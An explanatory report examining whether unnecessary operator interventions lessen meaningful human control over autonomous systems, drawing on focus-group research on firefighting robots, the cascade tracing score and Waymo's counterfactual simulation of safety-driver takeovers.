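# Do unnecessary operator interventions reduce meaningful human control?

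## What meaningful human control and false alarm mean

Fire brigades have begun to send robots into burning buildings that are too dangerous for people. Rotterdam's fire department, for example, has robots that explore a property and put out fires, although firefighters still steer most machines of this type by remote control, as Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman reported in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024). Many people in rescue robotics would like the robots to make more decisions themselves. That would leave less work for the operator, the person who supervises the system while it runs and can override it.

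Suppose a robot of this more independent kind is working in a burning office building. Everyone has got out, no firefighter has gone in, and the robot has to choose between searching the remaining rooms and fighting the fire. The choice doesn't affect anyone's safety, so the robot makes it without the operator and decides to fight the fire. The operator takes over the decision anyway, looks through the camera images, and orders the robot to fight the fire.

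An operator intervenes by taking a decision away from the system, stopping it or changing what it does. An unnecessary intervention, like this one, is a false alarm. The operator was clearly able to overrule the robot, and nobody came to harm. Two of the five experts in a focus group held by Verhagen and colleagues thought that such cases matter little. But the operator also misjudged either the building or the robot, and someone who often does so may lack the understanding that control requires. Whether a false alarm makes the operator's control over the robot less meaningful depends largely on what "meaningful" and "false alarm" mean, and both have fairly exact definitions.

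### Where the term comes from

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system that is good enough for people to remain morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase came out of the dispute over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of the United Nations talks on these weapons, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

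*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out critics' three main objections to autonomous weapons. They argued that robots of the near future would not be able to tell combatants from civilians as the laws of war require, that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine is wrong in principle, however well it performs, and that after a war crime or a fatal accident there might be nobody who could fairly be held responsible. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The demand for meaningful human control combined all three objections. It also had an advantage over the older demand for a human "in the loop", which does not specify what that human can do. Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing international humanitarian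 law.

The purpose of meaningful human control is clearer than its content. Veluwenkamp (2022) holds in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the concept should specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, which are situations in which no moral agent is responsible. A 2016 crash illustrates how such a gap might arise. A driver died in a car running in autonomous mode because the system mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. The driver did not make that error, the engineers were not in the car, and the car cannot be held responsible.

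Cases like this extended the concept beyond weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists discussions of it for automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and social media moderation. Automated driving has possibly seen the most applied research outside the military, according to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025). Surgery has seen less, since most surgical robots reproduce the surgeon's hand movements and there is little doubt about who is in control. There is also little doubt when a person operates a firefighting robot by remote control, but it becomes less clear who is in control when the robot makes its own decisions.

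### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory that engineers could design for, and they took its outline from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work in the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued that to be responsible for an everyday action, a person must act from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help, accept that this is a strong reason to go out, and still be unable to go. We excuse the person with agoraphobia because they cannot act on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the machine as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

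The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, in a sense of "respond" that goes back to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system's behaviour has to change when the reasons change, and it has to register the facts that bear on those reasons, including in circumstances that have not yet come up. Happening to do the right thing is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software gave correct answers by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A firefighting robot that judged danger to people only by the heat of a room would have the same defect, which might go unnoticed for months.

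The tracing condition requires that one can trace the system's behaviour to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The idea is familiar from drunk driving. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too drunk to be responsible for anything, but we trace the responsibility back to the earlier choice to drink, which the driver made with a clear head and in the knowledge of what might follow. With machines the trail can lead to other people: designers, programmers, commanders, operators. Somewhere along it there has to be a person who

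- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame that person for those effects.

The same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends any misuse, and the two groups together have all the required understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap.

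Two features of this theory matter for false alarms. The person whose reasons the system tracks need not be the operator, since a designer or a legislator may do as well. Nor does meaningful human control guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is culpable. So one cannot settle whether a false alarm reduces control just by pointing out that no one was hurt. (Philosophers also dispute what exactly tracking demands, and whether responsibility depends on it at all.)

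### Who decides, and when

Engineers more often describe control by the position of the human relative to the system's "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting.

With a human *in the loop*, the system needs informed human approval for everything it does, as with a remote-controlled firefighting robot. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and intervenes when necessary. With a human *off the loop* (or *out of the loop*), the system runs without an operator, like a robot that explores a burning building and makes every decision itself.

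*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes drawbacks of each position. Approval at every step creates bottlenecks, while a person off the loop loses skill and awareness and may be of little use when the system fails. A supervisor on the loop has to keep track of both the system and its surroundings, and trust the system to the right degree. Supervisors who trust it too much rarely intervene, and those who distrust it intervene too often, which, according to the paper, lowers performance and may endanger safety. False alarms, in the sense used here, arise only for supervisors on the loop, because a person who already makes every decision has no control to take from the machine, and a person off the loop has no means of taking control.

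None of the positions amounts to meaningful human control by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even a human in the loop may lack the information or the options to affect what matters, for example if the whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Methnani and colleagues conclude that a fixed position is not enough and recommend variable autonomy, the ability to change a system's level of autonomy while it runs, anywhere between full autonomy and complete remote control. Designers of such a system have to decide which aspects of its autonomy can change, who may change them (the human alone, or both human and machine), whether they change in steps or continuously, and why and when they change.

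Verhagen and colleagues chose a version for firefighting in which moral sensitivity determines whether the robot or the operator makes a decision. A situation is morally sensitive if a decision in it can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The robot estimates how sensitive each situation is, hands the sensitive decisions to the operator and makes the rest itself. It explains why it divided the work this way, and the operator can change the division at any time.

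Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built this arrangement in a simulation. Expert firefighters first named the features of a fire that they considered most important. Another 54 people then rated the moral sensitivity of various situations, and the researchers fitted equations to the ratings. For the choice between searching for victims and fighting the fire, the equation is

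M = 0.37 + *v* + 0.002*R* + *s*

where M is the predicted moral sensitivity on a scale from zero to six. The term *v* is 0 if there are no victims, 3.74 if their number is unknown, 4.63 for one victim and 4.65 for several. *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, and *s* is 0.39 if nobody has located the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

For a building with 100 minutes left and a known fire source, M is 0.57 if the building is empty, 4.31 if the number of victims is unknown, and 5.20 if there is one victim. In the simulation, one robot handed a decision to the human when M exceeded 3.5, and the other only when M exceeded 5.0. Both would keep the decision about the empty building and hand over the decision about the building with one victim. If the number of victims is unknown, only the first robot would hand over the decision. Because of such differences, the first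 robot gave 70.62% of all decisions to the human and the second gave 18.58%.

If the robot has recorded no victims when there is one in the building, its estimate falls from 5.20 to 0.57, and it keeps a decision that it should have handed over. Only the operator can then correct the mistake.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Verhagen and colleagues (2024) used signal detection theory to score how well operators do this. The method measures how well an observer distinguishes cases where something is present from cases where it is absent. Here, the thing to detect is a morally sensitive situation that the robot has classified as harmless, so they count only decisions that the robot has kept for itself. There are four possible outcomes, because the robot was either right or wrong to keep the decision, and the operator either intervenes or does not.

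| | Intervention needed: the situation is morally sensitive | Intervention not needed: the situation is not morally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator intervenes** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Operator leaves the robot alone** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The column depends on the actual situation, not on the robot's estimate or the operator's impression. An operator who had good reason to be suspicious but was mistaken has still produced a false alarm.

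A single outcome says little about an operator, so one counts the outcomes over many decisions and forms rates:

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)
- True discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- False alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Verhagen and colleagues use the hit rate, which is the share of needed interventions that the operator made, and the true discovery rate, which is the share of the operator's interventions that were needed. The false alarm rate, which is standard in signal detection theory, is the share of harmless cases in which the operator intervened.

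False alarms do not affect the hit rate, so an operator can have a perfect hit rate and still interrupt the robot constantly. The true discovery rate compares false alarms with hits, while the false alarm rate compares them with the occasions when the operator rightly did nothing. An operator can therefore raise many false alarms by one of these measures and few by the other.

In cars, cockpits and hospitals, "false alarm" usually means a warning that a machine gives without cause. This report calls that machine error a "false alert" to distinguish it from the operator's error. A firefighting robot gives a false alert when it hands a decision to the operator as morally sensitive although nothing is at stake. The operator who then decides has not taken the decision away from the robot, so the table does not cover this case.

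A machine's false alert can lead to an operator's false alarm. If an automated car sounds a warning on an empty road and the driver brakes, the warning is a false alert and the braking is a false alarm. In the burning office building, there was no alert. The robot had assessed the situation correctly and was dealing with the fire, so only the operator made a mistake.

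## What five experts were asked and what they answered

Designers of robots with variable autonomy increasingly have to show that people keep meaningful human control over them, but they have few ways to measure it, and the measures available before 2024 were subjective. Van der Waa and colleagues, for example, had asked people to rate eight statements on topics such as time pressure, responsibility and comfort with their decisions. Counting hits and false alarms looked more objective, because researchers could record what operators do in a simulated fire instead of asking them how it felt. Verhagen and colleagues convened their focus group to find out whether specialists thought that such counts, among other measures, were informative about control, though false alarms were a small part of the discussion.

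### The session and the six statements

The group met once, online, for about 90 minutes. Two of its five members were computer scientists, and the others came from engineering, law and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). All five had published on meaningful human control, four of them on how to make it measurable. Verhagen and colleagues wanted specialists because the discussion relied on ideas like the tracking and tracing conditions, which laypeople would have found hard to follow.

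The researchers asked the experts to respond to six statements and discuss them with each other. They worded the statements provocatively to get strong reactions. Three concerned the tracing condition and the "cascade" method, an existing way to score how well one can trace a system's behaviour to a person. The other three concerned what an operator's hits, misses and false alarms show about control.

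| Statement | Reported response |
|---|---|
| 1. Only subjective measures can capture the tracing condition. | One expert suggested an objective test: ask operators what the robot will do in a specific scenario, then let the robot run. |
| 2. The cascade method covers every aspect of tracing. | Some experts thought that it leaves something out. |
| 3. It would be a good idea to set a minimum cascade score that counts as sufficient tracing. | All five preferred aiming for the highest possible score. |
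| 4. If the operator misses a case because they are unaware that it is morally sensitive, the robot is not under meaningful human control. | Most thought that such misses indicate a low level of control. |
| 5. If the operator misses a case because they are overloaded, though aware that it is morally sensitive, the robot is still under meaningful human control. | All five thought that such misses indicate a lack of control. |
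| 6. The hit rate is important for meaningful human control, and the true discovery rate is not. | Two experts agreed. |

Verhagen and colleagues analysed the transcript with reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages with short codes, groups the codes into themes, and revises the themes until they form a coherent account of the discussion. In other versions, several people often code the same text and check how far they agree. The reflexive version treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the method, and here one person did all the coding. That person worked deductively, looking for passages that related to the existing literature and the team's own ideas about measurement. This is a reasonable way to collect suggestions for a new measure, which was the team's aim, but a weaker way to find out what experts believe, because the same team came up with the ideas,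 wrote the statements and interpreted the replies.

### Two answers about false alarms

In the background section of their paper, Verhagen and colleagues suggest that hits and misses are crucial for ensuring that humans make the moral decisions, "whereas false alarms and correct rejections are less problematic", so the view that false alarms matter little did not originate with the experts. The researchers turned this suggestion into a claim about rates in statement six, and asked the group to respond to it after explaining the difference between the hit rate and the true discovery rate.

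One of the two experts who agreed said that the true discovery rate is unimportant as long as operators who intervene, even unnecessarily, "keep awareness and keep responsibility". The other said that "it does not really matter if they intervene" when the robot is "kind of okay", but that it does matter if they fail to intervene when the robot is not okay.

The condition in the first of these answers excludes many cases. An operator who overrules the firefighting robot after studying the camera images, and who accepts that the decision is now theirs, knows what is going on and has taken responsibility for it, even if the robot was right and the intervention was a false alarm. But an operator who overrules the robot out of habit or panic, without looking at the images, may have little idea of what is happening in the building, and the expert's answer gives no reason to think that their control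 is meaningful.

The condition in the published quotation can also be read in two ways. The expert may have meant that false alarms are harmless to control only when the operator stays aware and responsible. Or the expert may have assumed that intervening generally keeps people aware and responsible, which is a psychological claim that could be false.

The other expert set no such condition. Taken literally, this answer would make it acceptable for an operator to take over every decision. That operator would never miss anything, but the robot would no longer decide anything and the operator would be back to controlling it remotely. The expert probably meant an occasional false alarm by an otherwise competent supervisor.

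Both experts were discussing control, and neither claimed that false alarms are harmless. A fire brigade could agree with both and still want fewer false alarms because they waste time during a fire.

Verhagen and colleagues report no position on statement six from the other three experts. We can't assume that these three agreed, because the researchers noted agreement elsewhere. When one expert said that the separate cascade scores are more informative than the final one, the researchers recorded that all the others agreed, and they made a similar note about the idea that control is a matter of degree. The three may have disagreed with statement six, had no opinion, or not been asked before the discussion moved on, so anywhere from two to five experts may have accepted it.

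The two experts who accepted statement six probably meant it, even though the statement was leading. People tend to agree with leading statements, especially if they have not thought about the question before. The experts also had little time to think, since ninety minutes for six statements leaves fifteen minutes for each. But all five rejected statement five, which was just as leading. They also rejected the minimum score in statement three, and one of them objected to the wish to quantify everything.

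The answers show that some well-informed people hold the view, but sincere agreement from two people cannot show that it is common among specialists, let alone true. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may repeat a focus group with new members until nothing new comes up. They held only one because they wanted a particular perspective from a specialised field. The experts' reason for the view, that an operator who intervenes unnecessarily may still be aware and responsible, deserves more attention than the number of people who gave it, because others can test it.

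### What the group said about outcomes and misses

The experts said more about the other statements, and some of their comments are relevant to false alarms, even though they were discussing something else.

Two of the experts said explicitly that meaningful human control is a matter of degree, and the others seemed to agree. On this view, control is never complete or entirely absent. Statement six, however, is worded as if a robot either is or is not under meaningful human control, and it is easy to agree that a few false alarms will not move a robot from one category to the other. An expert could consistently accept statement six and also believe that a few false alarms might reduce control somewhat.

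Most of the experts also thought that outcomes are an unreliable guide to control. A good outcome does not prove that control was present, nor a bad one that it was missing, since the person in control may simply have made an error. One expert added that a system can be under meaningful human control and still produce very questionable results. But two experts pointed out that better outcomes are one of the reasons for wanting meaningful human control. Another, who had at first doubted whether outcomes were a proper measure, came to think that they might be indirect evidence, and one expert thought that they give a good overall picture once there are enough cases.

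By the same reasoning, the single false alarm in the burning office building doesn't show that the operator lacked control, any more than the harmless result shows that the operator had it. Fifty false alarms in a row would be better evidence of a problem, but they wouldn't show what the problem was. The remark that interventions do not matter when the robot is "kind of okay" is slightly inconsistent with this reasoning, because it seems to depend on inferring from a harmless result that the operator still has control.

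All five experts agreed that an operator lacks meaningful control when overload causes a miss, meaning that the operator knows a situation is morally sensitive but has too much to do to step in. One expert explained that such a system is operating outside what one can reasonably expect of that person. Another said that control requires the ability to intervene in time and properly, and a third said that the operator's capacity was lower than their responsibility. None of them connected this with false alarms, although every unneeded intervention also takes up some of the operator's capacity.

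One expert distinguished between control and meaningful control in response to misses caused by unawareness. Strictly speaking, an operator who has the capability and authority to intervene is in control of the robot even if they don't notice a problem, but capability and authority alone don't make that control meaningful. The distinction is useful for false alarms, because an operator who overrules a robot that was doing fine has demonstrated both, but not an understanding of the situation.

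All five experts thought that judging how much control there was requires knowing why the operator was unaware. One said there was no meaningful human control if the operator had no means of noticing that a situation was morally sensitive. Another said that an operator who could do nothing about their unawareness should not be held responsible, and that the question is then whether a designer or someone else should be, or whether there is a responsibility gap. Several pointed out that a robot can be under meaningful human control because of how it was designed, even if the operator contributes little.

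From this, Verhagen and colleagues concluded that researchers should interview operators after a simulation about the reasons for their results. Two operators may have the same low hit rate, one because the robot overwhelms them with messages and the other because they lack experience. The first needs a robot that communicates less, and the second needs training.

There is no record of anyone asking for the reasons behind false alarms, and the researchers' example interview questions are all about misses. But the reasons for false alarms can differ just as the reasons for misses do. One operator might take over because the robot's explanation is unclear. Another might have seen the robot make a serious mistake the week before and no longer trust it with anything, while a third might understand the robot perfectly well and be checking on it deliberately. All three might have the same true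 discovery rate. If the reason for a miss determines how much control there was, the reason for a false alarm seems relevant too.

### The cascade score

After the session, Verhagen and colleagues proposed a method for measuring meaningful human control over a firefighting robot. It measures only the tracing condition, and they note that Veluwenkamp's argument for basing responsibility on tracing alone could justify this. They adapted the cascade method, which Calvert and colleagues had developed and tried out on the example of an inattentive driver struggling to take back control of an automated car.

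The cascade has four steps. At each step someone scores the operator on a six-point scale, and the result cannot be higher than the result of the step before:

1. *Operational control.* The human and the robot each receive a score for how much they control what happens during the task. The higher of the two is the result of this step.
2. *Involvement.* The operator receives a score for how involved they are. The result is this score or the result of step 1, whichever is lower.
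3. *Understanding and interaction.* The operator receives one score for how well they understand the robot and another for how well they interact with it. The result is the lowest of these two scores and the result of step 2.
4. *Moral responsibility.* The operator receives a score for how well they understand that they are morally responsible for the robot. The final result is this score or the result of step 3, whichever is lower.

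One can write the whole procedure as a single formula:

T = min(max(*h*, *r*), *i*, *u*, *x*, *m*)

Here *T* is the final tracing score, *h* and *r* are the operational control of the human and the robot, *i* is involvement, *u* is understanding of the robot, *x* is interaction with it, and *m* is understanding of moral responsibility. The final score is therefore as low as the operator's weakest point. An operator who doesn't understand the robot can't make up for it by being very conscious of their responsibility. This fits the tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand both the robot and their moral responsibility.

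The original method relies on judgement for its scores, but Verhagen and colleagues wanted to base them partly on measurements. For involvement and understanding, they suggested pausing the simulation at random moments, asking the operator about the fire and what the robot is doing, and using the percentage of correct answers. For interaction, they suggested using the operator's hit rate and true discovery rate. For moral responsibility, they suggested an interview and a count of how many outcomes followed firefighting guidelines, such as the rule against sending people in when the heat could ignite substances in the building.

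They illustrated the method with two imaginary operators, one overloaded and one inexperienced. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study, gives all of their scores:

| | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|
| Human operational control (*h*) | 3 | 3 |
| Robot operational control (*r*) | 2 | 2 |
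| Involvement (*i*) | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding of the robot (*u*) | 4 | 2 |
| Interaction with the robot (*x*) | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility (*m*) | 4 | 2 |
| **Final tracing score (T)** | **0** | **2** |

Both operators get a 3 at step 1, because 3 is the higher of the two control scores, and both keep it at step 2. At step 3 the overloaded operator's result drops to 0, because the lower of the scores for understanding and interaction counts, and this operator understands the robot well but is too busy to intervene properly. The 4 for moral responsibility at step 4 cannot raise the result. The inexperienced operator has a 2 for both understanding and interaction, so the result drops to 2 at step 3 and stays there.

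By final score, the overloaded operator has less control. But Verhagen and colleagues point out that this operator's score is easier to improve, because only the interaction score is low. If a quieter robot raised it from 0 to 3, the final score would also rise to 3. The same improvement would not change the inexperienced operator's final score, because the other two scores would still be 2. The researchers, like the experts, therefore recommend looking at all the scores, not just the final one.

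### Whether the score counts false alarms

False alarms affect the cascade through the interaction score. Verhagen and colleagues write that higher hit rates and higher true discovery rates both mean better performance. An operator who raises many false alarms has a low true discovery rate, and so should receive a lower interaction score. Because the final score can't exceed the interaction score, false alarms alone could lower the final score. Yet two of the experts whose advice the method draws on had said the true discovery rate is unimportant for meaningful human control.

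Later in the paper, the researchers plan to measure interaction in their next study by the hit rate alone. They present this as consistent with the method they have just proposed, but using only the hit rate makes a considerable difference.

Suppose that a robot keeps 20 decisions for itself, 2 of which it should have handed over, and that an anxious operator takes over all 20. The operator has 2 hits and 18 false alarms, so the hit rate is 100% and the true discovery rate is 10%. Suppose also that the operator's other scores, apart from interaction, match the overloaded operator's. If the hit rate alone determines the interaction score, that score is the maximum and the final score is 3. If the true discovery rate counts as well, the interaction score must be lower, but Verhagen and colleagues give no formula for combining the two rates or converting them into points. If it is 1, the final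 score is also 1, which is lower than the inexperienced operator's. Whether the anxious operator has more or less control than the inexperienced one then depends on whether false alarms count.

Saying that the true discovery rate measures performance and not control does not remove the conflict, because the method uses performance to calculate the tracing score, which is supposed to measure control. A more charitable explanation is that the planned study had a narrower purpose. The researchers especially wanted to know which of the robot's explanations help operators notice its mistakes, and the hit rate is the natural measure of that. But the hit rate does not show whether an explanation also makes operators intervene when nothing is wrong, so a robot that made every situation sound alarming might score very well.

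Verhagen's dissertation reprints both passages, the one with two rates and the one with the hit rate alone, without commenting on the difference. When Verhagen and colleagues carried out the planned study in 2025, with 72 participants, they used neither version and based the interaction score on the share of a participant's behaviour that was correct. Taking over a decision that the robot could safely have kept counted as an "inefficient" intervention and lowered this share, as a missed intervention did. The word "inefficient" suggests that the researchers were thinking of wasted effort. But the interaction score again set an upper limit on the final score for meaningful human control, so an operator's false alarms could lower the final score. Verhagen does not explain why false alarms should count after all, either in the chapter on that experiment or in the dissertation's conclusion.

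## What makes an intervention unnecessary

Before anyone can decide how much false alarms should count in a score for control, they have to decide which interventions were unneeded. People can mean at least three different things by that:

- *The situation called for no moral decision.* Verhagen and colleagues define false alarms this way in their 2024 paper.
- *The robot would have acted acceptably anyway.* The expert who was unconcerned about interventions when the robot is doing fine seems to have had this in mind.
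- *The operator had no good evidence of a problem.* A problem here is either that the robot has kept a decision that it should have handed over, or that it is about to do something wrong. What matters is what the operator could know at the time, even if it later turned out to be false.

In the burning office building, all three were probably true: nobody was inside, the robot was right to fight the fire, and the operator had no sign of trouble. But they aren't always true together. Suppose a robot fails to detect a victim, so it doesn't pass the choice between searching and firefighting to the operator, but it searches the rooms anyway by default. Taking over counts as a hit under the 2024 definition because someone's life depends on the decision, even though the robot would have done the right thing without the operator.

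The 2024 definition can also class an intervention as a false alarm when the robot needed it. For example, a robot in an empty building might be about to drive into a weakened stairwell and wreck itself. If nobody's welfare, rights or values are at stake, stopping it is a false alarm under the definition, although any competent operator would stop it. The definition is meant to separate moral decisions from other decisions, and it is a poor guide to whether a robot needs help with non-moral ones.

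### Four cases

The following cases show how the three meanings come apart and what each has to do with control.

| Case | Did the situation call for a moral decision? | Would the robot have acted acceptably? | Did the operator have good evidence of a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worrying reading.** The robot's sensor indicates a risk of explosion while a crew is standing outside. The operator stops the robot, but the sensor was faulty. | No | Yes | Yes |
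| **Habit.** The operator stops the robot at a doorway, as at every doorway, without looking at the camera images. The room is empty. | No | Yes | No |
| **Same decision.** The robot has overlooked a victim but is about to search the rooms anyway. The operator sees the victim on a thermal image, takes over and orders a search. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Worse decision.** The robot has found a mildly injured person in a burning office and is about to put out the fire before evacuating them. The operator sees the person, takes over and evacuates first, and the fire spreads. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

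The operator who reacted to the worrying reading kept control by watching the sensors, understanding what the reading meant and acting in time. Ignoring the reading would have been a worse sign, even though nothing would have happened. The intervention would give some reason for concern if the sensor gave such readings whenever steam reached it and the operator should have known that, because the tracing condition requires a proper understanding of the machine.

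The habitual stop is more worrying, because it had nothing to do with what was in the room. If there had been a victim whom the robot had overlooked, the same thoughtless stop would have counted as a hit, and the operator would have got credit for noticing something without looking. (Some habits have good reasons behind them. A fire brigade might tell its operators to stop at every doorway because the robot often overlooks people there. The evidence then lies behind the rule, and the operator needs no particular sign of trouble in each room.)

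The operator who made the same decision as the robot arguably gained control. The robot would have searched the rooms without detecting anyone there, so it would have been right by luck. With the takeover, a person who knew about the victim chose the search and could answer for it. Moral decisions are given to people so that people make them, including those the robot would have got right. Someone who cares only about the robot's likely behaviour would still call the intervention unnecessary, since the victim's chances were the same either way.

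The worse decision is based on a choice that Verhagen and colleagues built into their simulation. The general guideline for firefighters is to extinguish first and then rescue, although they may have to evacuate first if nobody has located the fire source and the smoke is spreading fast. If neither was true here, the operator made a mistake, but the experts in the focus group had pointed out that an operator can make a mistake while in control. Control would be in doubt only if the mistake came from not understanding the robot or the situation.

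The last two cases have the same answers in the table, even though only one of them ended badly. An intervention can therefore be needed and still do harm, or be unneeded and do little. The operator who evacuated first made an intervention that was needed under the 2024 definition but did harm, while the operator who reacted to the faulty sensor made an unneeded one and lost some time at most. Hits and false alarms record only whether the right party made the decision, not how good the decision was.

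An unneeded intervention isn't necessarily a mistake either. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study by researchers at the carmaker Porsche and the University of Catania, distinguishes mandatory takeovers, which the driving system's design requires in certain situations, from voluntary ones. It cites recordings of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were not mandatory. The drivers wanted the car to behave differently, in situations that had nothing to do with traffic. The study treats such takeovers as useful feedback about what drivers like. A count of false alarms would not distinguish them from takeovers by drivers who were confused or frightened.

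### Finding out what would have happened

The four cases are easy to classify because the descriptions include what the robot would have done. In practice, an intervention removes the outcome that would have shown whether it was needed, so an operator who stops the robot unnecessarily may go on believing that the stop prevented an accident. Misses are easier to identify because people can often see the damage.

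Some of the three meanings are harder to check than others. Firefighters can search the building afterwards to find out whether anyone was inside. Screen recordings and an interview can show what evidence the operator had. It is harder to find out whether the robot would have acted acceptably, because someone has to work out what would have happened without the intervention.

Developers of self-driving cars have had to do this for thousands of takeovers. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in the United States, tested its cars with trained operators in the driver's seat who could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company simulated what would have happened had they not done so:

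1. Start from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Feed the recorded sensor data to the version of the driving software that the car was using, and simulate the car's movement over the next few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved in response to the simulated car.
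4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity of the collision from what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

The third step is necessary because other people react to the car. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. If the simulation shows the car slowing down but replays the driver behind as recorded, the two may collide, although in reality that driver would probably have slowed down too. The unneeded takeover would then appear to have prevented a crash.

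The report covered 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven without operators between January 2019 and September 2020. There were 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 actual and 29 simulated, and the researchers expected none to cause severe injuries. In two of the 29, a real collision happened despite the takeover but would have been moderately more severe without it, so an intervention can be partly successful. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation produced no contact.

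If a takeover counts as needed only when the car would otherwise have touched something, the operators' true discovery rate was below 0.1%. This means that contact would have been rare, but it doesn't mean that the operators were usually wrong. Schwall and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of takeovers were for safety reasons. A car can also break a traffic rule, frighten a cyclist or block a junction without touching anyone. And the company wanted its operators to be cautious, so an operator who took over when a collision looked likely did the right thing even if the car would have stopped a metre short.

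The simulations also cannot settle individual cases. Schwall and colleagues call them informative but not definitive, since some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and some harmless simulations might have ended in a real collision if, say, the other driver had been distracted. In one case, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed that the driver would swerve in time, the simulation might have shown no contact, and the operator's takeover would have looked unnecessary.

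For simplicity, the models used in the 2020 report produced a single reaction to each situation, even though people's reaction times vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) simulates each scenario repeatedly with random variation, which yields a probability of collision. The method is meant for judging which collisions a skilled and attentive driver could avoid, but the same idea could apply to takeovers. If the car would have crashed in 30 out of 100 simulations, the takeover was neither clearly needed nor clearly unneeded. One can then treat need as a matter of degree or choose a probability above which a takeover counts as needed.

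Waymo has continued to use counterfactual simulation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a new release of the company's driving system. For one criterion, Waymo predicts a collision rate from observed and simulated collisions and near-collisions, and compares it with a benchmark for human drivers. Separate criteria cover improper stops and compliance with traffic rules, so a car could avoid every collision and still behave unacceptably.

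Regulators have also become wary of simple takeover counts. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles published the latest reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) and cautioned that they are not designed for comparing companies. It also proposed replacing them with more precise measures of safety-relevant events, including system failures and hard braking. These measures describe what the car did and depend less on how cautious the safety driver was.

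A fire brigade could also try counterfactual simulation, but it would be harder because the choice between searching and firefighting may affect a building for an hour, whereas Waymo has to predict only a few seconds of traffic. It would be easier in the simulated fires of Verhagen and colleagues, where the robots follow fixed rules and a researcher could rerun the same fire without the operator. But even a perfect replay would show only what the robot would have done, not whether the decision was a moral one that it should have handed over.

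### How the firefighting researchers estimated moral sensitivity

To estimate that, Verhagen and colleagues used their survey of 54 people. It described four decisions: whether to search or fight the fire, whether to extinguish or evacuate first, whether to send in firefighters to find the fire source, and whether to send them in to rescue a victim. Each decision had two versions with different details. The respondents rated them on the seven-point scale and explained what would have to change for their rating to be much higher or lower.

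This produced 1,153 data points. Since 54 people rating eight situations can give at most 432 ratings, most of the data presumably came from the follow-up question. In both versions of the rescue decision, for instance, the building would last 30 minutes, so only the follow-up answers could have shown how the remaining time affects the rating. People's guesses about how they would rate a situation are probably less reliable than their ratings of one they are shown.

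Each of the four decisions has its own equation, a linear regression model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the situation. For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating first, it is

M = 2.20 + 0.31*V* + *k* + *s*

where M is again the predicted moral sensitivity and *V* is the number of victims. The term *k* is 0 if smoke is spreading fast, −0.41 if it is spreading at normal speed and −2.22 if it is spreading slowly. The term *s* is 1.73 if nobody has located the fire source and 0 otherwise.

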